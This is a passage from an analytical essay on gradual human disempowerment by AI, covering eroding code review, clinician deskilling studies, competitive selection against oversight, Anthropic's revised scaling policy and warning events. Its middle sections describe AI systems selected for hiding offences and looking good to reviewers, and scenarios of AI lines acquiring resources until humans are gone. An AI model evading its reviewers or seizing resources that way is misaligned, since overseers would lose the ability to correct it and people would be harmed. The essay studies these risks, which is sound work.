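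He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of changes that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Perhaps the missing human reviews had caught few problems, or the AI reviewers caught them instead. But these measures miss some defects, as well as code that works today but will be hard to maintain in three years. Developers who no longer read the code are also less likely to notice parts that should be removed. The study covers a single company that was enthusiastic about AI and put no limit on spending for it, and developers chose when to start using the tools. It is therefore better evidence of how review can change than of how much it usually does.

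Other evidence suggests a similar but patchier decline. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. People consistently reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use. The rate for changes with signs of AI use was typically about eight percentage points lower, but this difference disappeared when each contributor counted equally, so a few prolific contributors probably account for it. For people who run fleets of AI agents, the review rate fell below 30%. Their rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before such agents were in use, so AI can't explain all of the difference between them and everyone else.

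In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a survey of 239 people, 77.8% said they had more changes to review since AI-written ones became common. Using AI to review them doesn't seem to solve the problem. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found no sign that AI review relieves developers of the extra volume, and its interviews suggest that teams turn to it because they already have too much to read. Of the developers surveyed, 89% said they check whether the AI reviewer's comments are valid, which is a new task.

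### Do people lose the skills they stop using?

An organisation can pay to give reviewers more time, but competence takes longer to restore, so it matters how quickly people lose it. In a survey of American health-care workers that Scientific American reported, 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI. Measurements of skill loss are much scarcer. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence that clinicians perform worse without AI after getting used to it.

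*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines four Polish clinics that introduced an AI tool in late 2021. The tool marks possible growths on the screen while a doctor examines the bowel, and it was on for some days and off for others. The study compares 795 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the tool was introduced with 648 done without AI in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The true fall could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. All 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

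Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors had become less motivated and less focused when the tool was off. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less while using similar AI. But the clinics were also much busier in the second period. Poland had suspended its national screening programme, so the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists and carried out 1,382 colonoscopies, with and without AI, compared with 795 before. Doctors who were rushed or saw different patients might have found fewer growths anyway. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warned against concluding that AI alone caused the fall.

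A later trial in Norway found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and measured how often they found a polyp at least 5 millimetres wide. For experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after the researchers took it away. For less experienced doctors, it was 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. Some of the less experienced doctors did few examinations in the last phase, and once the researchers allowed for differences between individual doctors, the group's final rate was about the same as its first.

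The two studies share an author, Yuichi Mori, but they measured different things, so their results don't directly contradict each other. The Norwegian figures are consistent with a small loss of skill among experienced doctors, but a loss as large as the central Polish estimate looks unlikely. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about a separate study of AI-assisted colonoscopy, also calls that study's findings reassuring. On present evidence, a few months of using AI sometimes makes experienced doctors worse at working without it, but often may not.

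Neither study provides much evidence about people who have never worked without AI, though a long transition would eventually fill whole professions with them. Even the less experienced Norwegian doctors had performed at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial. It is also uncertain how far findings about spotting growths on a screen apply to a caseworker weighing a doctor's letter against a claimant's account.

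### What a longer transition changes

The software company's review process changed in less than a year, far too quickly to train experienced reviewers. A benefits agency that moved more slowly could do better. Before cutting the time per claim from 18 minutes to 15, it could slip files with known mistakes into the reviewers' work and count how many they catch at each speed. It could also have people decide a random 2% of claims without AI. That would be 72 claims a day, enough to occupy 12 caseworkers full-time. If 120 people shared the work, each would spend one day a fortnight deciding claims unaided. They would stay in practice, and the agency could use their decisions to measure the AI's accuracy without relying on another AI system. This much practice could not replace 600 caseworkers in an emergency, but it would keep enough people skilled to teach the others.

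A slow transition gives the staff who can work without AI time to leave. Suppose the agency stops teaching unaided casework in the year it introduces AI, and a tenth of its staff leave and are replaced each year. After three years, 73% of the staff still know how to decide a claim alone. That falls to 35% after ten years and 4% after thirty. Professions with longer careers lose people more slowly, but even they would keep few of the same people for thirty years. The Polish doctors had been practising for 27.6 years on average, and the newest of them for eight. Thirty years later, the newest would have 38 years of experience, and almost all of the others would have retired.

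The people who replace them may not realise that anything is missing. A reviewer who remembers the old system might notice that refusal letters no longer mention a claimant's own account of her illness, but one who has only ever seen letters without it would have no reason to look for it. The agency would also lose its trainers and the managers who know what a good test of the system should include, and the tribunals that hear appeals could lose their expertise in the same way.

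Even so, the length of the transition matters less than how long people go without learning or practising the skill. If the agency takes thirty years to automate but teaches unaided casework for the first 25, the last group it trains will have finished five years before the transition ends. If it automates in ten years and stops teaching after the first year, the gap is nine years. A slow transition can therefore preserve competence better than a fast one, but only if someone keeps paying to teach a skill that staff rarely need. Each year in which the skill isn't needed makes that expense harder to defend, especially if rival organisations have dropped it. Students may also avoid a skill they expect to become obsolete, as Kulveit and colleagues fear.

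If the Polish result holds up, a short transition offers less protection than the turnover figures suggest, because those doctors got worse within months while still in their jobs. Keeping experienced people would then not be enough, and they would also need to work regularly without AI.

### When handing over a decision increases control

Davidson's objection, that a competent system may get people more of what they want than they would get by deciding for themselves, applies to the benefits agency too. Its 600 caseworkers never agreed about borderline claims. Suppose they wrongly refused 8% of the people who qualified, and the AI system wrongly refuses 2%. Parliament created the benefit so that people who qualify would get the money, and more of them now do. Parliament and most claimants have gained control over the outcome, even though the caseworkers have lost control over individual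 decisions.

*Who's in Charge* makes a similar allowance for individuals. Someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has GPS has lost a skill without becoming disempowered. By the paper's definition, losing a skill disempowers people only if they needed it to see the world accurately, judge what matters to them or act on their values.

GPS is an easy case, though. A driver knows where she wants to go, finds out on arrival whether the directions were right, and can buy a map if the device breaks. The agency would gain control by delegating only if Parliament were clear about who should qualify, someone who doesn't rely on the AI system measured how often it is wrong, and the agency could withdraw the system without leaving claimants unpaid. An agency that checks a random sample and keeps enough trained caseworkers can meet these requirements, even though people no longer read most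 of its decisions. Once AI checks AI and nobody draws a random sample, the 2% figure is only the systems' own estimate. An agency that can't turn its system off may still get excellent results, but it can't ensure that they continue.

User satisfaction can't replace such a measurement. For *Who's in Charge*, researchers from the AI company Anthropic and two other institutions used an automated tool to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, replace her moral judgments or lead her to act against her own values. Severe risks were rare, and the most common, that of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds got more approval than average. Some users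 sent personal messages that the AI had written for them and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

Moderate and severe risks also seemed to become more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers don't know why, and the kinds of people who leave ratings may have changed. They mostly measured the potential for harm, because a transcript seldom shows what a user did next. The conversations were private ones rather than decisions by officials under supervision. Still, the findings are a reason to doubt that people will notice when they have handed over too much, because they may be pleased with the result at the time.

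The comparison between caseworkers and AI also depends on each claim having a correct decision before anyone makes it. Many claims do, but in others caseworkers and tribunals have to work out what "unable to work" means, such as when a new illness appears or when jobs change so much that someone who could not have worked ten years earlier now can. A system that settles such cases is partly deciding what the benefit is for. Being more accurate than a caseworker does not qualify it to decide that, and many more such cases would arise over thirty years than over three.

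## How competition works against oversight, and whether more years make it worse

The benefits agency has no competitors. If it kept all 180 reviewers, claimants couldn't take their claims to a quicker agency, and Parliament could keep paying the extra salaries indefinitely. A company that did the same might lose its customers. Through this process, called competitive selection, organisations that delegate more grow while those that delegate less shrink. It can make oversight rare across an industry even if every manager thinks oversight is worth paying for.

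Suppose 100 mortgage lenders of equal size all use AI to assess applications. At 95 of them, a trained employee reads each file and can overrule the AI. The other five let the AI decide, so their customers get an answer in two minutes instead of two days. These five use the money they save on salaries to lower interest rates and advertise. They grow at 15% a year and the other 95 at 5%, compounding continuously. After thirty years, each of the 95 is more than four times its original size. None has closed, and no director has changed her mind about oversight. But each of the five is now 90 times its original size, and together they issue just over half of all mortgages without human review of the applications.

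### Selection without biology

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, explains such shifts with the theory of evolution, which he argues doesn't depend on genes. He takes three conditions for natural selection from the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals differ, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. The lenders meet all three. They differ in how much they oversee their AI, they mostly work the same way from year to year, and those with less oversight grow faster. Selection would stop if any one of these conditions failed. A law that made every lender read every file would remove the differences, and heavy damages for wrongful refusals might remove the growth advantage of lenders with less oversight.

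Hendrycks expects a company to drop its checks on AI much as the benefits agency did, after months or years in which nothing needed correcting, and then to give the AI more open-ended tasks. If the AI has written good advertisements from detailed instructions for a year, the company may simply tell it to produce the next campaign. To carry out such tasks, the AI may need access to bank accounts, control over other AI systems and the power to hire and fire. Companies that refuse to loosen their control in these ways lose ground to those that do.

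His main concern, though, is selection among the AI systems themselves. A system with the rule "don't break the law" has fewer options than one with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law", so the second will sometimes earn more. A lender that always renews its contract with the most profitable system could end up with one that hides its offences well, even though nobody there wanted that. Keeping a few reviewers might not help much, because the same process would favour systems that look good to reviewers.

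Hendrycks thinks the history of AI research already shows competition eroding safety. People could inspect and explain the rules in Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Developers later turned to deep learning, which performs better but is much harder to inspect. The switch shows that developers will give up transparency for performance, but it is weaker evidence that competition made them do so. The older methods couldn't do most of what language models do, so a researcher with no rivals would probably have switched too.

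### Pressure that continues when one firm refuses

Andrew Critch had described the same pressure two years earlier in the essay *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. It contains the original version of the production web, the loop of automated companies that trade with one another until they need nothing from people. Critch tells the story several times with different details. Companies automate their managers first in one version and their engineers first in another. In one, the companies abandon banks for digital currencies because banks are too slow, and in another the banks automate themselves to keep up. The outcome is the same each time because whoever falls behind at any step loses business to someone who doesn't.

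Critch compares this to a group of people walking to a restaurant. If one of them wanders off, the others keep going and he hurries to catch up. It can be easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere than to keep one person away. For the same reason, Critch doubts that aligning or shutting down one AI company's systems would be enough. He would also reduce the competitive pressure on all companies to a tolerable level, though he says nobody has yet worked out what that level is.

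In the version with automated banks, governments demand detailed reports from the automated companies, but some countries loosen their rules to attract them. Those countries' exports and output grow rapidly, and stricter countries either loosen their own rules or lose importance. Selection in the strict sense should work more slowly among states than among lenders, because there are fewer states and they rarely disappear. A state can also tax imports or keep foreign companies out. But governments can copy one another's laws within a year or two, so a rule can spread or vanish much faster than any state rises or falls.

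The essay does not argue for a fast transition. Critch thinks such processes can arise at any speed, and that a slow war would give peacemakers more chances to intervene than one that machines fought in minutes. Even so, he can imagine a slow war in which each side reluctantly keeps building autonomous weapons until nobody is left. He also points out that competition has sometimes raised standards.

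### What a small disadvantage does over thirty years

The lenders' example can be turned into a formula. Let *s* be the share of an industry's activity under real rather than nominal oversight. The share at the start is *s*₀, and *T* is the number of years. Activity without real oversight grows at some rate *g*, and overseen activity grows more slowly, at *g* − *c*. The difference, *c*, is the yearly growth disadvantage of oversight. Dividing overseen activity by the rest cancels *g* and leaves:

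*s*/(1 − *s*) = *s*₀/(1 − *s*₀) · e^(−*cT*)

An industry that starts with 95% of its activity under real oversight has 19 times as much activity with oversight as without. If *c* is 10%, as it is for the lenders, 92% of activity is still under real oversight after 5 years but only 49% after 30. If *c* is 1%, 93% remains after 30 years. The values of *c* are invented, so these percentages are only illustrative. Kulveit and colleagues expect strict human oversight to put firms at a significant disadvantage, perhaps enough to make them uncompetitive, but they predict only the direction of the effect and don't measure its size.

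Most of the loss comes late. Each year the share falls by about *c* × *s* × (1 − *s*), which is about five times as much at 50% as at 95%. With *c* at 10%, the industry loses 3 percentage points in its first five years and 12 in its last five, although the pressure stays the same. Hendrycks cites a similar result for living things, the statistician Ronald Fisher's theorem that a population adapts faster the more its members differ. An industry in which nearly everyone still oversees their AI has little variety, so selection changes it slowly. A straight-line projection from the first five years would badly underestimate the later losses.

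The formula assumes that no organisation changes its practices, but careful lenders would probably start copying the fast-growing ones long before the thirtieth year, which would speed up the loss of oversight. *c* could also be negative, or become negative suddenly after a disaster. If lenders without reviewers made expensive mistakes, paid more for insurance or frightened away customers, oversight would spread instead of shrinking.

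### Three assumptions about length

With *c* fixed, a longer transition always leaves less oversight. But a policy that changed the transition's length, *T*, might well change *c* too. People who disagree about whether slower is worse often assume different things about what happens to *c*. Three assumptions are common.

One possibility is that competition erodes oversight at the same rate each year, so a longer transition would erode more of it. Firms pay reviewers every month whether or not AI improves, and they reinvest their profits every year. Many firms could drop their checks using existing AI systems, so a pause in AI research wouldn't relieve the pressure to do so.

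This assumption needs another, because a slow transition is worse only if something at the end of it protects whatever oversight is left. For example, governments might pass permanent rules once advanced AI arrives, or its arrival might fix the balance of power for good. Otherwise, comparing the two societies at the end of their transitions is unfair, because it looks at one after five years and the other after thirty. If AI reaches its final level in five years, lenders will still be competing 25 years later, with more powerful AI, and by then the fast transition will have gone through as many years of selection as the slow one.

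Erosion might instead depend only on how capable AI becomes. A lender gains little by dropping its reviewers if its AI is often wrong, but a lot if the AI makes better decisions than they do. On this assumption, slowing AI progress would reduce *c* in each year by the same factor as it increased the number of years, so the same total loss would happen later. One reader of an essay on this subject takes this view of human control in general. He thinks it matters little whether the transition takes five months or twenty years, because people end up without a say either way. He still supports halting AI development, because each year of a halt gives people another year of life as they know it.

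Hendrycks comes close to this assumption when he writes that evolution depends on the number of generations rather than absolute time. If a generation is a new model from an AI company, slower research means fewer generations a year. But his idea can also support the opposite conclusion. He thinks many generations could pass in minutes if AI systems can copy and modify themselves. Thirty years would then contain far more generations than five, however slowly AI companies released new models.

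The third assumption is that a slowdown would lower *c* because governments or industries would use the time to agree on shared rules. If the law requires every lender to have a person read each refusal, they all pay for it, and careful lenders are at a disadvantage only to foreign lenders and those that cheat. A long transition under such rules could be safe. But a slowdown that bound only the most responsible firms would raise *c* by giving the rest a lead.

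All three can start from the same five-year transition, with *c* at 10% and 92% of activity still overseen at the end:

| What drives the erosion | *c* if the transition takes 30 years | Share still overseen after 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| The passing of time | 10% | 49% |
| How capable AI becomes | 1.7% | 92% |
| Competition, which shared rules reduce | 1% | 93% |

Because it lasts six times as long, a 30-year transition must cut *c* to a sixth to do as well as the five-year one. For example, if *c* were 60% a year in the five-year transition and 10% in the 30-year one, both would end at 49%. The 92% for capability is not reassuring, because it follows from the starting value.

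To combine these assumptions, suppose existing AI adds *a* to the disadvantage each year, shared rules take away *r* each year, and each of the *K* units by which AI improves adds *b* once. The total disadvantage is then (*a* − *r*)*T* + *bK*, which replaces *cT* in the formula. The *bK* term is the same at any pace, so extra years do harm if *a* is greater than *r* and help if *a* is less than *r*.

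### Evidence that would distinguish them

Researchers could look for firms that used the same version of an AI system for several years. If those firms kept cutting their reviewers' time and growing faster than careful competitors, time alone would be weakening oversight. If oversight instead fell shortly after each new model and then held steady, more capable models would be the better explanation. The case for that explanation would be stronger if countries that received the same model years apart ended up with the same amount of oversight.

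Rules are easiest to test where neighbouring countries or states adopt them at different times. Researchers could compare how fast overseen and unoverseen firms grew before and after each rule, and measure how much business moved across the border. A rule that closed the growth gap at home by driving the fast-growing firms abroad wouldn't have reduced *c* worldwide.

A simple comparison of careful and careless firms would be misleading, because a well-managed firm may adopt AI early and also grow quickly for unrelated reasons, which would make *c* look larger than it is. The case of the software company that doubled its output can't show whether time or capability eroded human review, because the company's AI tools improved during the same months in which its chief technology officer was demanding more changes. The case also involved no selection between firms, because managers changed how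 a single firm worked. A survey that found less oversight across an industry would have to separate firms that had changed their practice from firms that had only grown.

### A smooth, fairly kind transition

Some people who hope for a gentle transition don't count on shared rules at all. They expect a decentralised world to muddle through, as it has with earlier technologies. Raemon, who writes under that name on the forum LessWrong, grants these people nearly everything they could wish for and still expects a bad ending. *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* starts from these assumptions:

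- AI systems far more capable than people turn out to be somewhat kind.
- Researchers learn a lot from experiments on earlier systems, and people get better at controlling AI.
- Defences stop any one system from suddenly making itself vastly more powerful than the rest.
- Nobody can arrange a worldwide halt, and no single authority or coalition is in charge.
- Nobody fully solves alignment, which here means being able to trust even systems of almost unlimited intelligence, before groups of partly aligned AI systems dominate the solar system.

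Earth even begins with protected status and something like property rights, but competition undermines them. AI minds are easy to copy and modify, and sooner or later at least one line of them sets out to acquire as much as it can and passes this tendency on to its descendants. While the solar system has matter and energy to spare, kinder systems can leave people alone without losing much. When the spare resources run out, systems that leave the Earth its sunlight have less to copy themselves with than systems that don't. In terms of the formula, kindness has a growth disadvantage, and AI systems compete so fast that even a small disadvantage is enough for the kinder systems to lose out.

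Raemon takes much of this from the economist Robin Hanson, who calls the present a "dream time". For most of history, populations grew until people had barely enough to live on. For the past few centuries, wealth has grown faster than population, leaving people a surplus to be generous with. Hanson doesn't expect this to last. Raemon adds that even well-meaning people find it hard not to take from those who can't fight back, and gives European colonialism and America's treatment of its native peoples as examples.

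On these assumptions, Raemon expects most biological humans to be gone 10 to 80 years later. They might die, have their minds uploaded with doubtful consent, or have to change themselves beyond recognition to keep up. In a footnote, Raemon calls the 80-year figure and all of the optimistic starting assumptions very unrealistic. Raemon is very uncertain and asks for only moderate confidence that things would go badly unless people learn something new.

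The 10 to 80 years begin after AI has taken off, so the argument isn't about thirty years of cautious progress before anyone builds such systems. The damage would take only decades because AI systems would think and change so fast that one year could be like hundreds or thousands of years of history for them. Raemon therefore gives no reason to hurry, but the argument does imply that people would need lasting safeguards before the kinder systems lost their dominance.

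Falling behind also might not lead to dying out. One reader replied that if a region of space could be defended against any attacker, people who held on to theirs would lose the rest of the universe but survive, so their disempowerment would be relative instead of absolute. Another reader defended muddling through, arguing that nobody watching the first steam engines in 1712 could have planned a safe route to nuclear weapons and the internet, and that an authority strong enough to stop all harmful competition could itself become an inescapable tyranny. Raemon largely accepts that planning that far ahead is difficult, but hasn't seen anyone describe a lasting good outcome that doesn't depend on some very powerful safeguard.

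### Whether competitors could agree to stop

Selection is most reliable when there are many competitors and nobody can restrain them. The few dozen people who lead AI companies and governments could well negotiate with one another, but they mainly determine how fast capability grows. Thousands of lenders, hospitals and ministries decide how much to delegate, and there are far too many of them to reach an agreement by talking to one another. AI companies could help by selling systems that require a person's approval for certain decisions, though a customer in a hurry might prefer a competitor's system that doesn't.

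Repeated dealings keep the leading companies to their promises only if each company values its future income enough. Suppose two companies each earn 3 a year if both keep costly safeguards, and 1 if neither does. A company that drops its safeguards alone earns 5 for a year, after which the other drops them too and both earn 1 from then on. If a company values next year's income at *d* times this year's, keeping the safeguards is worth 3/(1 − *d*) to it, and dropping them is worth 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Keeping them is worth at least as much if *d* is 0.5 or more. If the other company takes two years to notice, *d* has to be at least 0.71. If one year's lead were enough to leave the rival behind for good, fear of retaliation would no longer restrain either company. Slower progress in AI helps because it makes a year's lead worth less.

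Repeated dealings can keep a few firms from weakening oversight to compete, and regulation can do the same for thousands. Hendrycks accepts that coordination on an unprecedented scale could stop natural selection among AI systems. A national legislature can require every lender to keep its reviewers and fine those that don't, but restraining rivals abroad would take a treaty.

AI might make agreement easier by watching for cheating and drafting terms that suit everyone. Raemon agrees that superintelligent systems would probably see the problem, and that an agreement among them would count as a solution. But they would have to reach it while those that cared about more than growth still outweighed the rest, and for minds that fast, a year's delay could be too long. Before then, a country might want its own AI to inspect how a rival trained its AI, to check that the rival's AI will keep its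 promises. But the rival would have good reason to suspect the inspecting AI of spying.

### A promise that depended on competitors

Competitive pressure has already changed one prominent safety commitment. In September 2023, the AI company Anthropic published a policy that tied stricter safeguards to more capable models. It described later versions as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable, which implied that it would pause if it couldn't put those measures in place. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment.

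Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful developers "would set the pace", and the responsible ones would lose the ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but considered it likely enough to prepare for. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

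Anthropic (2026) also gave other reasons in a post about the new version. It said that its capability thresholds had proved much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials might have settled the question, but they took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished. Anthropic also said that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that the strictest safeguards, such as protecting a model from the most capable state hackers, might be impossible for one company to achieve alone.

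The old promise was weaker than it looked. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, point out that a footnote had always allowed the company to relax its safeguards in some circumstances, and that the second version extended this to any case where a rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent protections. They already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. They stress that it kept all its existing safeguards, and they prefer an honest change to a promise the company would not have kept. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, likewise says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the text had always said Anthropic might drop key commitments if others didn't match them, though many people had understood it differently. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers think Anthropic broke its word. He considers "competitive pressures"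 an oversimplified but not wrong explanation.

Anthropic changed its policy because it expected to fall behind, which is a quicker process than the selection in the formula. No careless rival had outgrown the company and taken its place. The pledge was also about pausing AI development, so we can't use its removal to estimate how much growth a lender or a hospital gives up by keeping its reviewers.

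The commitments that replaced the pledge depend openly on other companies. Anthropic says it will delay a highly capable model as needed if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that catastrophic risk is contained, Anthropic says it will also delay its own model until its safeguards are at least as good as theirs. Both commitments require Anthropic to know a lot about its rivals, and neither applies if the evidence is missing or mixed.

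The policy also had some success in encouraging competitors to adopt safety frameworks. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within months of the first version, and Williams and Freund count eleven companies that have followed Anthropic. They worry that some of these companies will now copy Anthropic's retreat without adding the public risk reports that came with it. California, New York and the European Union have begun to require such frameworks by law. Those laws make it harder for a company to conceal how it manages its risks, but Anthropic still found that government action on safety had moved slowly through three years of rapid progress in AI. It had hoped that dangerous capabilities would prompt governments to act, but concluded that this wasn't happening by itself.

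## Whether slow change removes the warnings that move societies to act

Anthropic's hope had some basis in history. Governments often neglect a known danger for years and then act within months of a disaster. A visible harm or near miss that moves the public or governments to act is a warning event. Critics of a slow transition worry that it would produce too few of these, or that they would come too late. Their reasoning has four steps:

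1. Major safety reforms often follow a disaster that everyone can see.
2. A gradual loss of influence has no date, no single victim and no obvious culprit.
3. People judge change against what they remember, so each generation takes the situation it grew up with as normal.
4. People therefore act late, perhaps when they no longer have the means to act effectively.

### Thalidomide and the drug law of 1962

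Thalidomide illustrates the first step. The West German company Grünenthal began selling it as a sedative in 1957, and many women took it for morning sickness. It caused severe defects, often shortened or missing limbs, in more than 10,000 babies worldwide. The United States escaped most of the harm because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, withheld approval and kept asking for better evidence. Grünenthal withdrew the drug in November 1961.

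Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, but his bill was struggling in Congress. After the American press told Kelsey's story in July 1962, Congress passed a version of the bill, and President Kennedy signed it that October, less than a year after the withdrawal.

Doctors could trace the harm to one drug because the defects were so rare and distinctive. If thalidomide had made a common illness slightly more common, they might have taken much longer to notice. The reform also went beyond the failure that prompted it. American law already required companies to test drugs for safety, and the main new requirement was proof that a drug worked. But Kefauver had first set out to lower drug prices, and Congress dropped the patent provisions that he hoped would do so. A disaster can help to pass a broader reform that someone has already drafted, though not necessarily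 all of it. People also remember thalidomide partly because a law followed, so a list of such cases is little evidence of how often disasters lead to no reform.

### How quickly people get used to a loss

A simple model shows how the third step could work. Suppose people's influence over their institutions falls by 60 points on a 100-point scale, at a steady *v* points a year. Their idea of what is normal falls too, closing the gap with the present at a rate of 10% a year. After *t* years, the gap between what they consider normal and what they have is:

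gap = 10*v* · (1 − e^(−*t*/10))

However long the loss continues, the gap can't exceed ten times the yearly loss. A faster loss therefore feels larger, even if people end up in the same place:

| | Loss over 5 years | Loss over 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Points lost each year | 12 | 2 |
| Largest gap people notice | 47 | 19 |
| Points already lost when the gap reaches 15 | 16 | 28 |
| Years left after that | 3.7 | 16.1 |

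If people protest only when the gap reaches 20, they never protest the slow loss. But if a gap of 15 is enough, the slow loss may be the better of the two. Suppose a new law takes five years to pass and enforce, and then stops the decline. The fast loss would be complete before the law took effect, while the slow one would stop at 38 points. A slower transition can therefore either prevent protest or give it time to work, depending on how large a gap people tolerate.

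The numbers are invented, and nobody has measured that tolerance for AI. The model's most important omission is sudden events. It also leaves out statistics, old laws and history books, which let people compare the present with a past they don't remember.

### Disasters that come too late to help

If a disaster eventually happens, society might by then be unable to learn from it. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes two routes to human extinction or an unrecoverable loss of humanity's potential. The "decisive" route is a single abrupt event, such as a superintelligent AI system seizing resources. On the "accumulative" route, many smaller harms weaken economies, governments and public trust until a shock they could once have absorbed causes an irreversible collapse. She compares this to the fable of the frog that doesn't notice its water slowly coming to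 the boil.

Her main scenario takes place in 2040. AI-generated fakes have made reasoned public debate almost impossible, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and surveillance has taught people to censor themselves. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off power on three continents. Markets crash and people riot. Years of disinformation have left them too divided and distrustful to restore order together, and governments dealing with crises at home can't coordinate a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

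In a healthier society, a blackout on that scale might have led to a law like the 1962 one. Kasirzadeh argues that a society's ability to correct itself shrinks as harms accumulate, so each new disruption is more likely to make matters worse. She allows for partial recoveries. These could add to the danger, because each one would look like evidence that the system still worked.

One objection to Kasirzadeh's account is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more closely connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 became a global emergency. The pandemic supports her claim that shocks spread fast, but not her claim that a collapse would be irreversible. Her account also ends in a collapse, whereas under gradual disempowerment people could permanently lose their influence while basic services kept running and shops stayed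 stocked, so there might never be even a late warning.

She proposes that separate bodies monitor different sectors and share what they find, as financial regulators do when they watch for risks to the whole banking system. But she leaves open which early signals would show that a society was near a critical threshold. Until someone identifies those signals, the monitors could document a decline without knowing when to raise the alarm.

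### More incidents and more time to study them

A slow transition could instead produce more warnings, because people would use imperfect AI systems for longer and more of those systems would fail publicly while the damage was still limited. In an essay for Oxford's former Future of Humanity Institute, Cotton-Barratt and Ord compare a takeoff lasting years or decades with one lasting months, weeks or days. They measure the takeoff from roughly human-level AI to AI that far exceeds people in almost every area, or does almost all productive work.

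In a slow takeoff, researchers could study the kind of system they needed to make safe instead of guessing what it would look like. Cotton-Barratt and Ord think this could make the researchers' work several times more valuable. Concern would also spread far beyond specialists, perhaps matching or exceeding concern about climate change, and this could increase the amount of safety work hundreds of times. They conclude that people should generally push for a slow takeoff when they have the chance. For technical research, they recommend preparing for a fast one, since so little work would otherwise get done in time.

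Climate change is a less encouraging comparison than Cotton-Barratt and Ord suggest. Decades of gradual warming have produced much research, public concern and legislation, but they have also given economies more time to build around fossil fuels. Global emissions are still far higher than in 1992, when governments agreed the first climate treaty. Cotton-Barratt and Ord are also mainly concerned with AI systems that turn out to be dangerous. Researchers can examine and repair such a system, but they can't repair a country's declining need for its workers in the same way.

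A rise in incidents could also mislead people. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) warns that incident reports are likely to make AI look more hazardous when it is only more common. If incidents triple while use grows fivefold, for example, the rate per use falls by 40%. Anyone who took the higher total as a sign of growing danger would be wrong, and people might be less willing to listen to their next warning.

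Incident records also leave out most of what matters for gradual disempowerment. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026) selected 480 incidents since 2020 from a public database, and describes them as publicly visible failures, not a full count of the harm. The benefits agency's cut from 180 reviewers to five wouldn't belong in such a database, because a staffing decision isn't an incident. Over thirty years of slow change, the database could record many accidents and still omit nearly every handover of control.

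### Can the response wait?

Davidson suggests leaving most of the work on a gradual loss of control until it appears, because he thinks people could study it as it happened. He considers coups and AI takeovers more urgent, since by the time either is visible it may be too late to stop it, and powerful people or AI systems will resist anyone who tries. If a gradual loss of control threatened to take everything from everyone, everyone would have an enormous incentive to prevent it.

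That incentive would be greatest when people had the least power to act on it. Imagine a port where 1,000 dockers do all the work and can close it by striking. Most of them see no need to strike until automation has replaced 500 of their colleagues. By then, a strike would stop only about half the traffic. If they wait until 100 are left, their employer may be able to ignore them, unless those 100 do work the machines can't.

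Some means of response last longer than others. A tax on the profits of AI companies could come late, as long as parliament could still enforce it. Voters might also understand the problem far better after twenty years than after two. But if an agency discovers that it needs 600 experienced caseworkers, parliament can't supply them by passing a law. Waiting is reasonable only for remedies that will still be possible later. Somebody therefore has to identify in advance the remedies that can't wait, and this is some of the work that Davidson would postpone.

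His argument also relies on people hearing the truth in time. In his scenario, where companies stop offering honest AI systems, people ignore rigorous studies and treat warnings as attacks on their status. He doubts that companies would do this, because their own employees would want honest AI. If he is right, people would have good information, but they would still need enough bargaining power to use it.

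### Would people resist before a disaster?

In his August 2026 critique of the gradual scenarios, Jedlička disputes the assumption that people would stay passive until a disaster prompted them to act. He points out that people act on what they believe is happening, and that those beliefs can have real effects even when they are wrong. For example, a sound bank can fail because its customers think it is failing and withdraw their money.

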